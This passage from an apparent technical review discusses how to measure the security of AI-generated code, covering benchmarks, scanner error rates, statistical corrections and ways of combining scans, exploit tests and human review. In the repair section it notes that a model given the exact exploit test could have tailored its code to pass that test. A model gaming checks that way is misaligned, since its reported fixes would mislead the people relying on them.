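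The number of attempts can also affect whether a remedy appears to work. Peng and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt asking for secure code. With one attempt per task, as when a developer accepts the first answer, this lowered Llama 3.1 70B's functional-and-secure rate from 39.6% to 36.9%. With 50 attempts, it raised the rate from 61.8% to 65.9%.

### Are newer models safer?

Santos de Moura and colleagues used runtime tests and found that newer models write safer code. They tested 32 models from seven families, covering three generations of each, and generated 100 programs per model for each of CWEval's 119 tasks. In every family, programs from the newest main model were more likely to both work and pass the security tests than programs from the first. Among the newest main models, the share of programs that worked but were insecure still ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for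 Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Even with the same programs and tests, the size of the improvement depends on the measure. Google's main models are the clearest example:

| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 69% | 94% |
| Works and is secure | 38% | 66% |
| Works but is insecure | 31% | 28% |
| Insecure share of the working programs | 45% | 30% |

Google's models appear much safer in the second row but little changed in the third. Both results are correct. The newer model gets many more tasks right, and most of those additional programs are secure, but it still produces almost as many working programs with a flaw as the older one. An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues used the same benchmark and concluded that models were getting smarter but not safer, partly because Llama, the only family of downloadable models it tested, showed no significant improvement.

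CWEval is older than most of the 32 models, so some may have been trained on its tasks. That could exaggerate the improvement, but it doesn't explain why nearly all the newest models still fail on log injection, in which an attacker forges log entries by putting line breaks in the input.

Veracode, which sells security scanners, reports almost no progress over a similar period. Its test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four weaknesses and four programming languages. The model fills in the missing part of a function, and Veracode's own scanner checks the result. The average pass rate was 55% in the company's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025), 55% in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), and 56% in its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026).

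The pass rates for each weakness, most recently from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), are just as steady:

| Edition | SQL injection | Weak cryptography | Cross-site scripting | Log injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 80% | 86% | 14% | 12% |
| Spring 2026 | 82% | 86% | 15% | 13% |
| July 2026 | 83% | 87% | 15% | 12% |

Each weakness has the same number of tasks, so the overall pass rate should equal the average of the four rates in the last row, which is 49%. The 56% figure must therefore cover a different set of models or leave out some results. It appears to pool more than 100 models tested since the programme began, and such an average changes slowly even if the newest models improve. But the pooling can't be hiding a large improvement, because the 11 models in the July ranking averaged between 53% and 60%. The best of them passed 68% of the tasks, and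 six passed between 50% and 53%.

The choice of weaknesses is a more likely reason for the flat trend. Models already do well on two of the four, so even perfect scores on both would raise the average by only 7.5 points. They nearly always fail on the other two. In those tasks, Veracode gives the model a single function without indicating which variables hold a visitor's data, and acknowledges that the model therefore can't know what to sanitize. The tasks therefore partly measure whether a model sanitizes everything as a precaution. CWEval's task descriptions, by contrast, state when a value comes from a user if the task doesn't already make that clear.

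Scanner errors could also flatten a trend. When the share of vulnerable programs changes, the share of flagged programs changes by only

recall + specificity − 1

times as much. For CodeQL on Firouzi and Ghafari's hand-labelled programs, this factor was about 0.23, so a real improvement of ten points would look like one of about two. Veracode says that it chose weaknesses its scanner detects very accurately, and for that reason didn't review the results by hand. If that is true, the factor is close to 1 and scanner errors explain little of the difference between the two studies.

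Veracode also doesn't test whether the programs work, so it gives newer models no credit for solving more tasks correctly. It checked a small subset by hand and found that programs were extremely rarely secure only because they didn't do the task, which removes one possible distortion.

The two studies agree on more than their headlines suggest. Both find that models almost always fail on log injection, and that security improved greatly with GPT-5 but has not improved since. In Veracode's tests, GPT-4.1 passed 59% of the tasks, GPT-5 passed 70% and GPT-5.5 passed 68%. In the runtime study, the share of programs that worked but were insecure fell from about 31% for GPT-4o to about 10% for GPT-5, then rose to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

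The runtime study and Veracode disagree about cross-site scripting. In the runtime study, OpenAI's main models eliminated it and Google's reduced it substantially, while Qwen's still failed nearly every time. Veracode's average of 15% combines all vendors and uses different tasks, so the method is only one possible cause of the disagreement. Veracode also has a commercial interest in finding that generated code needs scanning, and its July announcement recommends its own products. This doesn't make its figures wrong, but a claim that models have stopped improving needs support from independently designed tests.

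### Do models keep their order?

Changing the method can change every model's score without changing the ranking. When von Arx and colleagues replaced BaxBench's exploits with generated ones, more than twice as many programs counted as insecure, but the models ranked in the same order. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on secure code generation, describes a scanner's label as a property of the checker and an exploit test's result as a property of the code. But the BaxBench programs were the same both times, so the results of exploit tests also depend partly on the checker.

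The order is safe if the oracle makes errors at the same rates on every model's code and flags vulnerable programs more often than secure ones. A model with more vulnerable programs will then also have more flags, apart from chance. Lunghi and colleagues' figures show what can happen when the error rates differ. Each cell gives the share of working programs that a scanner flagged, followed by the share that the benchmark's oracle classed as insecure:

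| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 3.5% / 62.0% | 5.4% / 81.1% | 5.9% / 87.3% |
| BaxBench | 34.3% / 41.0% | 37.3% / 61.2% | 83.3% / 66.7% |
| RiskyPy | 89.6% / 45.5% | 76.8% / 58.0% | 75.5% / 56.6% |

On SecEvalPlus, the scanners ranked the models in the right order even though they missed nearly all the insecure programs. On BaxBench, scanners and exploits also give the same order, but DeepSeek's lead over the larger Qwen model is only 3 points by scanner and 20 points by exploit. On RiskyPy, DeepSeek looks like the worst of the three models according to the scanner and the best according to the judge. The models didn't all solve the same tasks, so some of these differences may come from which programs worked.

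### Correcting a scan with a labelled sample

A team that has scanned thousands of programs can label a small random sample by hand, including programs without a flag, and use it to correct the result. From the labels, the team calculates the scanner's recall and specificity, and then estimates the base rate for the whole set:

base rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

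This is the Rogan-Gladen formula, published in 1978, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It is the equation for the flag rate from the first section, solved for the base rate. Most recent work on the formula, including *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), concerns model judges, but the arithmetic is the same for scanners.

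On Firouzi and Ghafari's programs, CodeQL had a recall of 0.34 and a specificity of about 0.894. With these error rates, the formula gives:

| Flag rate | Calculation | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.014 / 0.234 | 6% |
| 20% | 0.094 / 0.234 | 40% |
| 25% | 0.144 / 0.234 | 62% |

After correction, the last set has about ten times as many vulnerable programs as the first, whereas an uncorrected scan would show only about twice as many. Most flags in the first set are false positives, because CodeQL would flag 10.6% of the programs even if all of them were secure.

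The correction also magnifies errors. Dividing by 0.234 is the same as multiplying by about 4.3, so a flag rate that is one point too high raises the estimate by 4.3 points. Errors in the other two figures matter more or less depending on the base rate:

| One-point error in | Shift at a 6% base rate | Shift at 40% | Shift at 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 4.3 points | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |
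| Specificity | 4.0 points | 2.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Recall | 0.3 points | 1.7 points | 2.6 points |

If few programs are vulnerable, the team needs an accurate specificity most of all, so it should label plenty of secure programs.

Some oracles are too weak for their results to be corrected. Dai and colleagues published hand-checked results for 42 programs, half of them vulnerable. Llama 3.3 70B, used as a judge, flagged all 42, so its recall was 1 and its specificity 0. With those values the correction formula divides by zero, as it should, since a judge that flags every program gives no information about which ones are vulnerable.

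Error rates from one set of programs may also be wrong for another. CodeQL flagged 2 of the same 42 programs, or 4.8%. With the error rates from Firouzi and Ghafari's programs, the formula gives a base rate of −25%, when the true figure was 50%. A negative rate is obviously wrong, but if CodeQL had flagged 12%, the same error rates would have given a believable estimate of 6%, which could also be very wrong.

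The formula tolerates a difference in the share of positive cases between the labelled sample and the full set. Experiments in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found almost no bias when these shares differed. However, the oracle's accuracy on each kind of program must be the same in both sets.

### Why comparing two models is harder

Labelling takes time, so it is tempting to measure a scanner's error rates on one model's code and use them for every model. Suppose model B writes more vulnerable code than model A, but in a style that the scanner often misses. The specificity is 0.894 for both:

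| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True base rate | 40% | 50% |
| Scanner's recall | 34% | 20% |
| Flag rate | 20% | 15% |
| Estimate using A's error rates | 40% | 20% |

The uncorrected scan already ranks the models in the wrong order, with B ahead by five points. The correction widens that lead to 20 points and also makes the result look more trustworthy.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data, where model judges marked two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's recall + specificity − 1 was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. On these questions, a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models gave the wrong sign for the difference in accuracy, with high confidence. Fiedler recommends calculating recall + specificity − 1 separately for each model,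 and trusting a shared correction only if the values are close and neither is small.

Separate samples avoid the bias but need more labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes a comparison with 48 labelled cases per group. Correcting each group separately left too much uncertainty to show which group had the higher rate.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a later method that makes better use of the labels. It starts from the share of vulnerable programs in the labelled sample and uses the scan only to adjust it:

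estimate = vulnerable share of the sample + λ × (flag rate in the full set − flag rate in the sample)

Suppose reviewers find that 42% of 200 programs are vulnerable, and the scanner flags 22% of those 200 but 20% of the full set. The sample was probably slightly riskier than the rest, so the estimate should be a little lower than 42%. The weight given to the scan, λ, determines how much lower. PPI++, a refined version of this method, chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, which is small if the scanner is poor. With CodeQL's error rates, λ would be about 0.35 and the estimate 41.3%.

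The benefit is largest with a weak scanner. The margins below are approximate 95% ranges for 200 labelled programs and 10,000 scanned ones, with a base rate of 40%:

| Method | Recall 0.34, specificity 0.894 | Recall 0.90, specificity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen formula | ±23 points | ±4.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.5 points | ±3.6 points |

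With the weak scanner, the Rogan-Gladen correction is much worse than ignoring the scan and reporting the 200 labels. Prediction-powered inference, which adds the 10,000 scans, is only slightly better than the labels alone. With the accurate scanner, prediction-powered inference cuts the margin of error nearly in half.

Prediction-powered inference needs labelled programs from every model in a comparison, because it starts from each model's own vulnerable share. This protects against ranking the models in the wrong order, as in the example of models A and B, but adding a model to the study requires another round of manual review.

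## How can the three methods be combined?

The methods miss different flaws, so a team that uses several can catch flaws that one alone would miss. The team then needs a rule for combining the results. It can accept a program only if every method passes it, reject a program only if at least two methods flag it, or use a method that takes little effort to select programs for one that takes more.

### What each rule does to errors

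Suppose 400 of 1,000 programs are vulnerable and the methods make unrelated mistakes. The scanner has a recall of 40% and a specificity of 90%, the exploit tests have 50% and 98%, and the reviewer has 60% and 90%. The last column counts only the programs that the reviewer must read to decide the verdict.

| Rule | Vulnerable programs rejected | Vulnerable programs accepted | Secure programs rejected | Programs to read |
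|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only if all three pass it | 352 | 48 | 124 | 649 |
| Reject only if two agree | 200 | 200 | 8 | 270 |
| Scan, then review only flagged programs | 96 | 304 | 6 | 220 |
| Reject after a successful attack, then review the other flagged programs | 248 | 152 | 18 | 139 |

The strictest rule accepts the fewest vulnerable programs but rejects a fifth of the secure ones. Reviewing only flagged programs lets through the largest number of vulnerable ones, 304, because the reviewer never sees 240 of them.

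The last rule catches more vulnerable programs than the majority vote and needs about half as much reading. A majority vote counts a successful attack as only one of three votes, so a program can pass if the static scanner and the reviewer both miss the flaw. Voting also works poorly when the methods find different flaws. In Elder and colleagues' study of OpenMRS, requiring agreement between methods would have discarded 822 of the 823 flaws that the static scanners found.

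Majority voting can fail even among tools of the same kind. *Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Smart Contracts* (2024) tested static scanners on programs that run on a blockchain. The best single scanner found 72% of the vulnerabilities. A majority vote among seven scanners found 6.9%, and only 36.1% of its reports were correct.

The figures for the four rules are calculated as if the methods' mistakes were unrelated, which is optimistic. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, showed that the benefit of combining techniques depends on how good each one is and on the dependence between them. Dependence can arise even if no method influences another, because some flaws are harder to find than others.

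Suppose half of the 400 vulnerable programs have obvious flaws and half have subtle ones:

| | Recall on obvious flaws | Recall on subtle flaws | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Exploit tests | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Reviewer | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Each method's overall recall is the same as before, but the strictest rule now accepts 102 vulnerable programs instead of 48, nearly all with subtle flaws. Reviewing only flagged programs now rejects 132 vulnerable programs instead of 96. When the same flaws are hard for different methods to find, one method is less likely to catch what another misses, so a rule that relies on this does worse. A rule that requires two methods to agree does better, because they more often catch the same flaws.

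### Attacking code that two scanners passed

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo used scanning as a filter in the opposite direction, attacking only code that the scanners had passed. They collected 1,355 Python files: 810 from RedCode, which contains adversarial scenarios; 424 from CyberNative, which contains vulnerable code written by language models; and 121 from SecurityEval. They removed any file in which Bandit or Semgrep reported a finding, however minor.

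The small model GPT-5.4 nano then read the remaining files, looked up the matching CWE entries and listed suspected flaws. It did this five times per file, and a suspected flaw counted only if it appeared in at least three runs. The same model next wrote and ran attacks on each suspected flaw in an isolated container. It again did this five times, and at least three runs had to succeed.

| Stage | Input | Result | Time | Tokens |
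|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit and Semgrep | 1,355 files | 654 files without a finding | 77 seconds | None |
| Model reads the code | 654 files | 394 suspected flaws in 235 files | 10.5 hours | 24.6 million |
| Model attacks the code | 394 suspected flaws | 120 confirmed flaws in 83 files | 18.2 hours | 71.7 million |

The pipeline confirmed a flaw in 12.7% of the files that both scanners had passed. Counting the 20 attacks that partly succeeded would raise the share to 14.5%. Another 208 attacks failed, and 46 were inconclusive.

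The two model stages took 28.7 hours and used 96.3 million tokens, or about 14 minutes and 800,000 tokens per confirmed flaw. A scanner took about 0.05 seconds per file, so the researchers recommend attacking selectively.

These were the most frequently confirmed types:

| Type of flaw | Confirmed | Did either scanner report this CWE in other files? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) | 27 | Yes |
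| Weak random number generator (CWE-338) | 15 | No |
| Insufficiently random values (CWE-330) | 14 | Yes |
| Password hash that is too fast (CWE-916) | 9 | No |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 7 | Yes |
| User control of a file name or path (CWE-73) | 6 | No |
| Resource allocation without limits (CWE-770) | 6 | No |
| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | 6 | No |

Some gaps in the last column may be differences in labelling, since CWE-338 is a narrower form of CWE-330. Missing authorization is more likely to be a real gap, because general rules rarely cover it.

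The 12.7% mostly reflects RedCode, which supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed flaws. CyberNative supplied 12 and SecurityEval 2. The attacks confirmed 34% of the suspected flaws in RedCode but only 5% of those in SecurityEval, whose tasks are closest to ordinary programming. The rate could be much lower for code that developers get from an assistant.

The confirmations are also less independent than they look, because the same model proposed and confirmed the flaws, and no person checked its verdicts. The attacks confirmed all 29 suspected randomness flaws. As Pourleyli and colleagues acknowledge, such a test often shows only that the generator isn't a cryptographic one, which the model's reading of the code had already established. Runtime evidence is weak for both randomness and resource consumption flaws, which together make up 62 of the 120 confirmations.

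Some of the attacks counted as "failed" may also never have taken place. The paper reports 1,304 container runs for 394 suspected flaws, but testing each flaw five times means 1,970 attempts. If the 1,304 runs cover all five rounds, at least 666 attempts ended without running an attack.

The researchers call their rate a lower bound because nobody attacked the 419 clean files in which the model suspected nothing, and because the container had no network access. The rate is a lower bound only if missed flaws outnumber false confirmations.

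Nobody attacked the 701 flagged files, so the study can't measure the scanners' false positives or their recall, which depends on how many of those files are vulnerable. For the same reason, it doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that a clean scan is evidence of reduced risk. Testing that would require attacking the flagged files too and comparing their vulnerability rate with that of the files that scanned clean.

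### Reviewing code that the tools flagged

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 Python tasks to seven AI agent systems, all running GPT-4o mini, and obtained 1,030 usable results. They selected patches that passed the available functional checks but had a severe Bandit finding or a high exploitability score. They calculated this score without attacking the code, by adding points for patterns such as user input and dangerous commands and subtracting a few for safeguards.

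One researcher read all 252 selected patches and confirmed that 170 (67%) were vulnerable. Of these, 131 were fully vulnerable and 39 had a partial defence. In one typical failure, the agent added a length check to a program open to command injection but left the dangerous command in place. The tests used only harmless input, so the patch passed.

A second researcher labelled 35 of the patches. The published kappa of 0.71 measures agreement on the verdict and the type of failure combined. For the verdict alone, kappa is 0.63, even though the two researchers agreed on 28 verdicts and only 27 combined labels. Kappa is higher for the combined labels because there are more possible labels, which makes agreement by chance less likely. The researchers disagreed about whether 5 of the 35 patches had any flaw. The first researcher also saw the tools' findings while judging the patches.

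Nobody reviewed the patches the tools passed, so the study measures the precision of the selection but not its recall. Pourleyli and colleagues checked only what their scanners passed, and Bai and colleagues checked only what their tools flagged. A study that compares passed and flagged programs has to check some of both.

### Using one method to guide repairs and another to check them

In a repair pipeline, one method finds a flaw, a model tries to fix it, and a second method checks the result. Lunghi and colleagues' tests of scanner-guided repairs showed that the order of the methods matters less than whether the check is independent of the feedback the model received.

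Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, used a model's own report as the feedback, then reran functional and exploit tests. The programs were versions of a course website that ChatGPT had written in JavaScript, Python and PHP. The model had up to four rounds to repair a whole project, a part built for one group of requirements, or a single known flaw:

| What the model repaired | Cases | Secure and working after one round | Secure and working within four rounds |
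|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Part of a project | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| One known flaw | 20 | 17 | 20 |

The counts in the last row are for ChatGPT-5. Smaller repairs succeeded more often, but the model also had more help with them. When repairing a single flaw, it received the exploit test later used to check its repair, so it could have tailored its code to that test.

The PHP project shows why both exploit tests and functional tests are needed. From the second round on, the exploits no longer worked, but the project also failed all its functional tests. Exploit tests alone would have recorded a successful repair. The Python project counts as repaired in the third round, but its exploit results are marked "errors". If the attack scripts crashed, those results don't show whether the project was repaired.

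Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, designed their system, FALCON, to catch such empty tests:

1. A model writes short scripts that call the program with hostile input. It doesn't specify what the right result would be.
2. The system rejects any script that replaces the function under attack or performs the dangerous operation itself. Otherwise a script could open a forbidden file on its own and report a leak. In tests on whole code repositories, this step removed about 11% of the scripts.
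3. A crash check and 21 handwritten detectors examine a record of what the program did. A model judges only the cases they leave undecided.
4. If an attack succeeded, the coding model receives the script, the record and the reason, and repairs the program.

If no valid attack remains, the verdict is "no evidence" instead of "secure". This third verdict is worth adopting in any combination of methods, because it distinguishes programs that withstood a valid attack from programs that were never tested with one.

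Le and colleagues compared four sources of feedback over five rounds on CWEval, with GPT-5.4 mini writing the code. None of the sources had access to the benchmark's own tests.

| Source of feedback | Gain according to that source | Gain in functional-and-secure rate |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON's attacks | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| A model judge reading the code | 16.0 points | None |
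| Security tests in which a model also specified the right output | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

The last two sources indicated progress that the benchmark's tests didn't confirm. Running the program wasn't enough by itself, since the model-written tests also ran it but took their expected outputs from the model.

GPT-5.2 was also more accurate on the narrower question. It was right 88% of the time when it judged the record of an attack and 61% when it judged the source code, and judging the source code cost about twice as much. The benefit was smaller in whole repositories, where FALCON raised the share of tasks that passed the security tests by only 3 to 5 percentage points.

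The same researchers also tested combinations directly, by training a small Qwen model with different security scores as its reward. After training, these were its functional-and-secure rates:

| Security score used in training | Functional-and-secure rate |
|---|---|
| Static analysis | 57.1% |
| A model trained to score code security | 54.5% |
| Static analysis and the scoring model | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 68.7% |
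| FALCON and static analysis | 70.9% |
| FALCON and the scoring model | 77.3% |

Combining static analysis with the scoring model, neither of which runs the program, did not improve the result, but adding either one to FALCON did. The pattern was the same with an even smaller Qwen model, except that static analysis and the scoring model together gave a slightly worse result.

A repair can also break something that worked. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) have a model write one functional test and one security test before any code exists, then keep both unchanged. The system accepts a repair only if it makes a failing test pass without making a passing test fail. Such a rule would have rejected a repair that stopped an exploit by breaking a working website.

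### A design for 1,000 programs

In an invented example, a team wants to know how many of 1,000 generated programs are vulnerable. 800 of the programs were generated from 20 shared specifications, and the other 200 each have their own.

The team first tests whether the programs work. Al Mamun and Uddin found that 73% of programs from four open-weight models worked when the prompt had no security instructions, and that 29% of the working programs failed CWEval's security tests. At a 73% rate, 730 of the team's 1,000 programs work, 584 with a shared specification and 146 without.

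The team then scans all 730 programs and attacks the 584, because each exploit test can be reused on about 29 of them. Suppose these are the results:

| | Attack succeeded | No attack succeeded | Not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner raised a flag | 45 | 75 | 30 |
| Scanner raised no flag | 80 | 384 | 116 |

The team handles each group differently:

- It rejects the 45 programs that both methods caught.
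- For the 80 programs that only the attacks caught, one person checks the logs, because an unsound exploit could have failed every program with the same specification. Suppose all 80 are confirmed.
- Two reviewers read the 75 programs that have a flag but survived the attacks, and find 30 vulnerable.
- They also read the 30 flagged programs that nobody attacked, and find 15 vulnerable.
- They read a random sample of the 500 programs that passed every check applied to them. The sample has 80 of the 384 attacked programs and 40 of the 116 others.

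The team should mix the sample with the disputed programs, because reviewers who know which programs passed everything may read those less carefully.

Suppose the team finds flaws in 8 of the 80 programs sampled from the first group and 10 of the 40 from the second. Applying those rates, 10% and 25%, to the full groups gives about 38 and 29 vulnerable programs. The team had found 170 vulnerable programs before it read the sample, which is 23% of the 730. Adding the estimated 67 brings the total to 237, or 32%.

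Without the sample, those 67 programs would count as secure. Reviewers would see only programs that some method had already questioned, so they could never discover a flaw that the scanner and the attacks had both missed. Both methods would also look better than they are. Among the 584 attacked programs, the estimates would be:

| | Recall without the sample | Recall with the sample |
|---|---|---|
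| Scanner | 75 of 155 (48%) | 75 of 193 (39%) |
| Exploit tests | 125 of 155 (81%) | 125 of 193 (65%) |

With 8 flaws in a sample of 80 programs, the number among the 384 could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 71. Reviewers also miss flaws, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

At five minutes per reading, two people need 37.5 hours to read the 225 programs they both review, and the log checks take about 7 hours. Writing the exploits adds 60 hours if an expert needs three hours per specification, as for a web application. The total is then about 104 hours, slightly less than the 122 hours it takes to read all 730 programs twice. If a model writes the exploits and a person spends 15 minutes checking each set, the total falls to about 49 hours.

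Reviewers need to check a larger sample when the model writes safer code. In Al Mamun and Uddin's tests, 84.7% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's programs worked without special prompting, and 81.2% both worked and passed the security tests. At those rates, 1,000 programs would include 847 working ones, of which about 35 would be vulnerable. If reviewers then found no flaws in a sample of 120 unflagged programs, up to about 2.5% of all the unflagged programs, or around 20, could still be vulnerable. That is more than half the number already known.

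### Estimating what every method missed

The overlap between two methods gives another estimate of what remains unseen. Suppose a scanner finds 40 real flaws in a program, attacks find 30, and 12 are common to both. The attacks found 12 of the scanner's 40 flaws, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all the flaws, their 30 finds imply a total of 100:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two methods together found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain unseen.

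Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. According to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers first applied it to software inspections in 1992.

The calculation assumes that the methods are independent, so that the attacks are as likely to find a flaw that the scanner found as one that it missed. This can fail in two directions:

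- If both methods find the same easy flaws, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. In the extreme case, the program has another 50 flaws that neither method could ever find, such as missing business rules. The counts would still be 40, 30 and 12, and the estimate would still be 100, although the true total is 150.
- If the methods specialise in different flaws, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. With 4 flaws in common instead of 12, the estimate would be 300.

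False positives also raise the estimate. If the scanner had reported 10 false flaws along with its 40 real ones, and nobody had removed them, the calculation would give 50 × 30 / 12 = 125. Chance also affects the overlap, so even with independent methods, an overlap of 12 is compatible with a total of about 65 to 130.

Austin's counts for two health-record systems show how badly the assumption can fail. The static scanner found 1,371 flaws there, and pairing it with each of the other techniques gives a separate estimate for the same software:

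| Second technique | Flaws it found | In common with the static scanner | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory attacks | 12 | 5 | 3,290 |
| Planned attacks | 100 | 6 | 22,850 |
| Runtime scanner | 732 | 5 | 200,714 |

If the techniques were independent, the three totals would be similar, but the largest is about 60 times the smallest. This is partly because the static and runtime scanners' reports are hard to match, so anyone who uses this method first has to decide what counts as the same flaw.

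With human inspectors, capture-recapture tends to underestimate the number of defects. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that software inspections don't fully meet, and propose a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimates were substantial. A scanner and a set of attacks count as only two inspectors, and they differ from each other far more than two people reading the same document do, so their estimate could be too low or too high.

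The overlap can still be used to check the random sample, with no extra work. In the 1,000-program design, the scanner caught 75 of the vulnerable programs that the team attacked, the attacks caught 125, and both caught 45. The estimated total is 75 × 125 / 45, or about 208, compared with 193 from the sample. If the sample estimate had been 300, both methods would probably be missing some type of flaw, which the reviewers' notes on the sampled programs could help identify.
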